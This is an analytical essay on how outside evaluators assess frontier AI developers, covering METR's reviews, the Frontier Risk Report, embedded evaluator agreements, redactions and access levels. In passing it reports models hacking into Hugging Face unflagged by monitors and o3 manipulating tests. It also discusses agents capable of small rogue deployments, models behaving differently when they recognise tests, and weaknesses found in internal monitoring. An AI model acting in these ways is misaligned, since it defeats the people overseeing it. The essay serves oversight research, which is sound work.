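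The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and its technical report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic's models were also running without the safeguards it uses on public versions. Hacking tests have good reason to leave safeguards off, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, but it was a mistake to have so little else in place. Anthropic wrote in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

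That supports Chan's complaint about tests, but not necessarily about all internal use. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents, for example. In the same August post, it admitted to problems in training that no outsider had raised publicly. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. In some cases, automated monitors had correctly flagged an environment, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Such admissions are more useful than general testimony because they specify what went wrong and how often.

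### The developers missing from the record

METR lists five reviews of developers' risk reports, all of them Anthropic's, and no comparable review for OpenAI, Google or Meta. METR was among the outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss. All three companies also joined Anthropic in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. But METR made its own assessment in that project, so it didn't directly test whether a company's published conclusions are sound.

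METR's two tests of internal monitoring are the closest thing to a matched pair. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get around part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Although any serious attack on a security system is likely to expose some weakness, both companies have large technical staffs, and one or two outsiders found new weaknesses in three weeks.

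Anthropic's record may look better than the industry's because the company chose to be reviewed. A developer that expects a bad review has less reason to invite one or to write a detailed risk report. Anthropic's record could also look worse, because outsiders can only find errors such as a miscounted survey answer if a developer writes a report. In either case, readers can't use that record to judge how far to trust a developer that has stayed out of the process.

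Four agreements also prove little about Anthropic itself. If its overall verdict were wrong in 30% of its risk assessments and METR always noticed, METR would still agree four times in a row about 24% of the time (0.7^4). The assessments also cover similar models from one company, so they provide less evidence than four independent cases would. METR judged the risk to be low each time, and when the risk really is low, a careless developer reaches the same verdict as a careful one. A harder test would be a dangerous model that was also worth a great deal of money, but no published review covers one.

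The errors along the way may be more informative, because all six made the situation look safer than it was: the miscounted answer, the neglect of partial automation, the doubt left out in August, the first explanation of the break-ins, the overlooked fourth incident and the hole in the filters. If errors were equally likely to go either way, all six would understate the risk only once in 64 times. That figure overstates the case against Anthropic, because safety reviewers look mainly for understated risks, and overstating a risk attracts fewer complaints. But Anthropic found at least three of the six errors itself, and it had a strong incentive to publish any mistakes that had made its models look too dangerous.

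## Whether one outside body can compare rival developers fairly

METR has come closer than anyone to assessing several developers in the same way. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the resulting Frontier Risk Report as the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. That is METR's judgement of its own work, but few comparable reports exist.

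### One report on four companies

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. METR asked all four about the same subjects: what the models could do, how employees used and monitored AI agents, and the pace of progress. It then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could be published. The companies saw a draft of the joint report a week before publication, but METR notes that they had no right to approve it.

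METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious countermeasures. The opportunity came partly from weaknesses in monitoring.

This verdict applies to the four companies as a group. METR (2025) had planned to assess each developer separately and combine the results into a judgment about the whole industry, not a ranking, and in the report it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies". A hospital or an insurer trying to choose between the four could not compare them from the report, though METR's staff could.

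The method still had two features that a fair comparison needs. METR looked at all four companies in the same month. When evaluators test each model at its release, a developer that released in January can look safer than one that released in June only because models became more capable in between. METR also assessed companies rather than products, so it covered models that no customer had seen.

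But assessing developers only as a group can hide which one is the problem. In a hypothetical year, if three developers each ran a 0.1% risk of a disaster and a fourth ran a 2% risk, the group's risk would be about 2.3%, most of it from the fourth. A regulator who knew only the group figure wouldn't know which company to inspect.

METR also let any company leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. A company that expected to come out badly could have left, making the industry look safer in the report. METR's website lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon isn't in the Frontier Risk Report. That pilot may well have been a separate project, and there is no sign that Amazon withdrew from this one. Still, because companies could leave silently, readers can't rule out a withdrawal by any absent company.

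METR said it accepted such terms because it depends on good relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. An evaluator that published a ranking would face more of this pressure, because the company ranked last could decline to take part next time. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

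### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Two of the four companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had tried a more direct comparison the year before. In summer 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model so they wouldn't interfere with the tests.

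In the exchange, when a user tried to get a model to ignore its standing instructions, Claude followed them slightly more often than o3 and much more often than OpenAI's other models. Claude was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On difficult factual questions, it refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved best. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Yet o4-mini looked robust in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. Both results may be right, because resisting a trick is a different skill from refusing a harmful request, but a buyer who read only one company's results would have got an incomplete impression.

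The test of standing instructions also shows how a rival's test can be unfair without anyone intending it. OpenAI's testers had found conversations that worked against particular OpenAI models, and the company replayed them to Claude. A trick developed against one model is less likely to work on another, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. This bias favoured Claude, which may have had weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had looked for. In one jailbreak test, the grader's mistakes counted against Claude, which matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for them.

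VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to help businesses choose the models that suited them. OpenAI was more careful in its own post, writing that differences in access and each company's familiarity with its own models made an exact comparison difficult, and warning against sweeping claims. It also thought independent evaluators, such as the American and British government institutes, could be particularly valuable in standardising the tests. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers as calling the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

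The two companies don't seem to have repeated the exchange. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so buyers got a comparison that was already dated.

### How the set-up changes the score

A tester with no product to sell avoids the rival developers' conflict of interest, but it still has to decide how far to adapt a test to each model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result. Astra achieved it on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard one. Mowshowitz quotes both scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) he gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable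 5.2 on the standard set-up.

Anthropic's model therefore leads by almost nine points if both use the standard set-up, and OpenAI's leads by 21 if only Astra gets an adapted one. The standard set-up may suit one model better than another, but adapting it for only one model favours that model. It would be fairer to spend the same effort adapting the set-up to every model, and to publish both the standard and adapted scores. For dangerous abilities, the adapted score is probably more important, because a determined attacker would adapt the tools too.

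Once models can get a perfect score on a test, it also can no longer show which of them is more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure", even in public models.

Other common tests still show differences that are hard to attribute to the set-up. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance, out of the questions it can't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A month later, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, it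 reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The effort settings weren't identical, with Astra and Opus at maximum and Carbon at high, but a lawyer checking a fact would want to know about a gap this large, and OpenAI has little reason to advertise it.

Even so, a model with a low hallucination rate can still give many false answers, because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and half of the rest wrongly gives 20 wrong answers. One that answers 20 correctly and 30% of the rest wrongly gives 24, despite its lower hallucination rate. A neutral tester would publish both the rate and the number of wrong answers, whereas a developer could advertise whichever made its model look better.

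### Whose model marks the answers

Many evaluators use AI graders because people are slow and expensive, and the best graders are often made by the companies under test. Evaluators have good reason to be wary of this. When Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, it reported that models preferred their own output to better work by humans (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

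If OpenAI's model marked answers from both OpenAI and Anthropic, a similar preference could decide a close contest even if no one at OpenAI cheated. Epoch's finding doesn't prove this would happen, since it concerns human work rather than a competitor's, but a grader that fails to recognise better work by a person is a risky choice for judging a rival.

One partial remedy is to have both models grade. Suppose model A picks its own answer in 65 of 100 pairs, and model B picks A's answer in 45. If both are equally biased towards their own answers, the unbiased figure is halfway between, at 55, and A is slightly better. If one is more biased, 55 is wrong too, and the evaluator needs human graders to find out by how much.

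Epoch graded the models' work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though neither fully met the standard on any task. Yet the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An organisation with no stake in the winner found a clear leader by one method and a rough tie by another, so a buyer using a neutral assessor would still need to judge which method matters more for their purposes.

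### Two figures for Anthropic's progress

The estimate for a single company can change depending on which models are included. To investigate whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR calculated Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

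Including other companies' models can change a figure about Anthropic's, because an index of this kind has to estimate how hard each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. Extra models can change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which in turn changes the estimated improvement from one Anthropic model to the next.

METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later speed-up look bigger than it was and favour the estimate of 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would exaggerate their ability and distort the common scale, and 1.9 might be nearer the truth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

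The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 is larger than it looks. Cotra attributes progress to better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of the growth, and computing power grows no faster than before, then a total speed-up of *g* requires algorithms to improve 1 + (*g* − 1)/*s* times as fast. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total, which corresponds to a share between two thirds and a half. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in her simple model effective labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

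By this arithmetic, a total speed-up of 1.9 would require about 5.5 to 8 times the labour, while a speed-up of 1.4 would require only about 2.5 to 3 times. Both calculations assume that AI caused all of the speed-up. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know which speed-up estimate is more accurate.

Competitors' records also suggest another explanation for the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from this training later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

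METR accepts part of this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. As Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted the reasons for that view, so readers can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's. An equally deep investigation at OpenAI might show whether OpenAI's earlier speed-up had the same cause.

Access to unreleased models matters too. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. He thinks one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. nostalgebraist disagrees and sees the faster trend in public data. METR presumably didn't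 have matching internal scores from Anthropic's competitors, so its broader comparison would have had to rely on shallower evidence about them.

### Depth in one company or breadth across many

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees a little over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. If the same team investigated seven developers one after another, it would need at least 77 weeks, and the first findings would be about 15 months old by the end. In those 15 months, at 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress as it used to make in nearly two and a half years. Seven teams working at once would avoid the delay, but they would need 17 or 18 people, about half of METR's staff, and would all have to apply the same standards.

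The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, chose breadth instead. For its index of developers' safety practices, it sends companies a survey, asks them to leave out confidential information, and promises to publish all the answers in full after grading, so that readers can compare them and dispute the grades. But at Anthropic, most of the evidence METR found most informative was confidential, and the survey would miss it. A company may also get a better grade than a rival with stronger safeguards because it writes better answers.

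*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that developers don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks without making it safer. A developer that trained its model on imitations of a common test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, could outscore a competitor with a safer model. An evaluator would therefore need to keep some tests secret and ask what was in each model's training data.

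A workable compromise might be to run the same few tests on every developer's best internal model, in the same weeks and with the same budget, and then conduct a longer investigation at each company. The tests would allow comparison on a few points, and the investigators could look for problems the tests missed. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could try this with two competitors before attempting seven.

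### The developers outside the comparison

The Frontier Risk Report doesn't cover xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek make many of the strongest open-weight models. Because the report omits all these developers, readers can't use it to judge whether the four participants are more careful than the rest of the industry, or whether customers would take on more risk by switching to a cheaper open model.

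Evaluators can test and retrain an open-weight model without asking its developer. But they can't learn from a downloaded model how the developer's staff use its unreleased successor or who monitors it. The Frontier Risk Report was about those things, so an evaluator would need Moonshot's cooperation to add the company to it.

Open weights also make it harder to say what counts as the same test. If the evaluator tests every model without safeguards external to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic partly did in 2025, a closed model gets no credit for filters that protect the public. If it tests each product as supplied, an open model may get credit for safeguards that a user can remove in an afternoon. To compare the danger to the public, it seems fairer to test the closed model with its filters and the open one after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards. The evaluator should also test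 the closed model without filters, in case someone steals its weights.

Chinese developers might reasonably doubt that an American or British evaluator is neutral, even if it has no financial ties to any AI company. China doesn't belong to the international network of government AI institutes, so joint testing through that network wouldn't include Chinese developers.

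## What outsiders must be able to see and publish

Even an evaluator that both American and Chinese developers trusted could judge only what the developers let it see, and the public would learn only what the evaluator could publish. Until autumn 2026, most evaluators had access to a finished model for a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some evaluators inside their companies, on terms that limit how much anyone else can learn from the evaluators' findings.

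### Why testing the finished model is not enough

In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's o3, a new reasoning model, before its release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time than it had for o1, an earlier model. METR expected o3 could score higher with more elicitation, so its results were closer to a minimum than an estimate. METR also caught o3 manipulating tests to get better scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

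More time would have improved the estimates, but METR wrote that testing a model's abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". Apollo Research has since given three reasons why.

Some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, long before an outsider tests the model. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

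Risk also depends on the company's procedures. A model is more dangerous at a company whose monitors miss half of its AI agents than at one that watches all of them, and an evaluator cannot find out how much a company monitors by testing the model alone.

Models may also recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real. A tester who sees only its answers will find misbehaviour in 1% of runs. A tester who can also read its chain of thought could exclude the runs in which the model wrote that this was probably a test. Out of 1,000 runs, about 50 would remain, and the model would misbehave in about 10 of them, which is the true rate of 20%. This works only while models write down such suspicions. Once they stop, the tester needs access to the model's inner workings.

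Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had something to gain. But METR made much of the same argument in early 2025, before any developer offered such a role.

### Two ways to grade access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings of "access": access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They wrote the paper partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

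Evaluators usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they can send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model arrives at an answer, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With white-box access, they can examine the weights, follow the calculations inside the model and retrain it.

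Charnock and colleagues combine this with information to define three levels:

- Access level 1: black-box access and minimal information.
- Access level 2: grey-box access and substantial information.
- Access level 3: white-box access and comprehensive information.

More access of any kind makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also creates more opportunities for leaks and takes more of the developer's staff time, though Charnock and colleagues think technical protections and safeguards borrowed from other industries could probably deal with this.

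In the three levels, access and information increase together, but in practice they don't always. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR saw a great deal of internal data about unreleased models but never used the models. Black-box testers use a model but see little internal data about it. Separate ratings for model access, information and time would be more informative than one overall level.

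In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The table gives their definitions, with examples added only for illustration.

| Level | How the auditor works | Might catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides | A miscounted survey answer in a risk report | A problem the company hasn't noticed or mentioned |
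| 2 | Sees more internal information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | A gap in a safety filter that nobody had reported | Records that staff had carefully selected or altered |
| 3 | Has deeper access over a longer period | A few employees hiding a bad result | A deception organised by the company's leaders |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | A powerful model whose existence the company denied | Very little, if anyone knew how to do it |

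Brundage and colleagues want level 1 as a starting point and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The embedded evaluations of autumn 2026 seem to fall between the two. Evaluators see far more than they did a year ago, but the developer still decides which requests to grant.

### The September pledges and the agreements that followed

In a September essay, Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators' job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

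Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and Mowshowitz has collected many of the terms.

| | People and time | Subject | Access | Who sets priorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, on a pledge of ongoing access | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Close to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | METR, in its November assessment | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
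| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and some staff | Four claims set out in advance | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then OpenAI's monitoring | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR, within the chosen run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
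| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | Transluce, within the access OpenAI grants | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The inner workings of models | Mainly what OpenAI's researchers need | Findings as the work progresses |

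OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness the company still has to fix, but a long one could keep a warning from the public until the model is obsolete.

Under Goodfire's agreement, unlike the others, findings go first to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. That is valuable, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to see it as a check on OpenAI.

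METR has the opposite arrangement at OpenAI, where its subject is narrow but it is free to decide how to investigate. It will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and can change its approach as it learns more. But it can't pursue a finding into another training run unless OpenAI agrees.

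Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its terms allow it to publish results only about released models. The public therefore won't see what it finds about the risk from internal deployment, which is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will read them. It will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

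### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was one of the researchers who criticised OpenAI's programme to NPR. She said the assessors have very narrow remits, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Slack messages would show evaluators what employees tell one another when no evaluator is present.

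If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. An engineer worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to go ahead on those terms.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. There is a good case for some rule like this, because employees can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip. But under this rule, OpenAI decides whether to confirm facts that only its own staff know.

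OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees the company hasn't approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors could examine "some of the most sensitive tools and models" in depth.

Both sides can be right about the facts. The assessors have deep access to a few things, but Altman promised employee-level access. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI therefore hasn't yet kept the promise, but it still may, since it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader one in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves some credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners and has plausibly met its weaker commitment under the White House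 Accord.

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its own pledge, but only for one evaluator, METR. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but they get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what deep access can produce. A small team did the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026, mostly before Anthropic announced employee-like access.

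According to Brinsa, METR got more access from Anthropic than it had expected. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and could ask researchers what the numbers meant. It also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. An outsider who knows only the release dates can't tell how long a model has been in use inside the company, perhaps to help build the next one.

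Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that split. Cancelling the check harms public knowledge more than a redaction would, because METR doesn't know the answer either and so can't take it into account, as an evaluator can with a redacted figure.

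METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

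Some of the weaker evidence stayed in, such as informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji. On average, they said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight because people can feel much more productive while their experiments still wait in a queue for computing power. The estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be far more informative, are missing.

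When Anthropic let METR in, the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that the company would have no veto over METR's conclusions. This proved true when Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that put the company at or near one of its own danger thresholds. But a company without a veto can still make a conclusion very hard to check.

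### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This reason is plausible and partly about safety. If METR had published which techniques speed up research most, competitors could have copied them, and a report meant to warn about rapid progress could have sped it up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such techniques secret. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

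Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

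A committee of MPs might leak, but it does not compete with Anthropic. The refusal would be easier to defend if Anthropic had offered another way for a public body to check the evidence, such as a confidential briefing or a reading by government experts. When Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, it told the US government before it told the public, so it knows how to share sensitive findings this way.

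### What readers can conclude without the evidence

A reader of METR's report can conclude that a competent outside team saw the internal data and believed that progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic broadly agrees, according to White's letter, though its agreement adds only a little evidence. The finding is awkward for a company that has promised to be careful, but good news for prospective investors.

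Readers can't check whether METR made a mistake, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine METR's most important evidence. METR, by contrast, caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer because it could examine the survey. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The problem is worst for predictions. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most consequential statement in the report, and Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, among other things. Mowshowitz extrapolates from the report to AI that improves itself without human help within about a year, and Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence in about the same time, though both call this extrapolation naive. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, so even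 she had to take her colleagues' word for some of it.

Verdicts also tend to lose their qualifications as they spread. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary is fair, but it leaves out the range from 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to tasks with clear answers. Other researchers could have corrected the simplification in detail if METR had been able to publish its evidence, but without that evidence they can only repeat METR's caveats.

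Redactions have mattered much less in METR's other work. In 2025, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to its first sabotage report were justified on balance, and in 2026 redactions mostly didn't affect the conclusions of the Frontier Risk Report. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Once a company has closed the gaps in its monitoring, it can reveal them without helping competitors build better models, but evidence about what speeds up AI research is valuable to competitors almost by definition. So redactions are likely to be heaviest where the risk is that AI will accelerate its own development, which is also where outsiders have the fewest other sources.

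METR did secure an important protection, according to its companion review of Anthropic's risk report. It could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Without these disclosures, readers could mistake a heavily redacted report for a complete one. Readers still can't use them to check a conclusion, but they can see which conclusions to treat with caution.

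Even this protection works only if the evaluator is willing to use it. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its mild complaint about Anthropic may fully reflect its view, but an evaluator with stronger objections would also have a reason to express them mildly.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes having access to a company from having evidence about its models. An evaluator with an office pass and access to every Slack message could still learn nothing reliable about the models if it didn't know what to look for or what would count as an answer. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

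Apollo's answer is that the developer should state its safety claims and let evaluators try to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI it will examine four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which means undermining their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
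4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Claims like these are much better than a general assurance that a model is safe, because an evaluator can say what evidence would refute them. They also make redaction less harmful. If Apollo reports that the third claim is false, readers learn something definite even if OpenAI removes the details of what the model did.

But the third claim is much easier to refute than to verify. A single clear attempt would refute it, while verifying it would require Apollo to be sure it had missed no attempt in an enormous number of transcripts. Anthropic's search for hacking incidents in August covered about 481 million. If an evaluator read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from a collection that size and found no attempts, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% contained one, which could still be up to about 481,000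 transcripts.

An AI system can search the whole collection, as Anthropic's did, but the result then depends on whether the system recognises subversion. Anthropic's first search overlooked a whole set of relevant tests. Evaluators could check the searcher by secretly planting known examples and counting how many it finds. If it found 90 of 100, they would know that it misses roughly a tenth of cases like those, but it might miss many more of a kind they hadn't thought of.

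The wording of the claims also matters, because a developer would naturally prefer claims it expects to pass. An evaluator that tests only those may miss the most serious problem. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within OpenAI's training run usefully complements Apollo's method. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess, which should help readers notice when an important claim is missing.

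### Protecting both sides' secrets

Evaluators also need to keep some of their questions secret. If a developer learns the questions in a private test, it can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the test worthless. Some questions about weapons are also dangerous in themselves. A drawback of working on a developer's premises and equipment is that the company may be able to see what the evaluators type.

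A secure enclave could let an evaluator test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into while it is running. Both sides first check a signed record of the software that will process their material. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions. The enclave releases only what the two have agreed on, such as the final score. However, both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves.

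A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof avoids that dependence on the chip. It lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model. But the proof takes a great deal of computation for large models, and it can't show that the test was a good one or that the developer submitted its most dangerous model.

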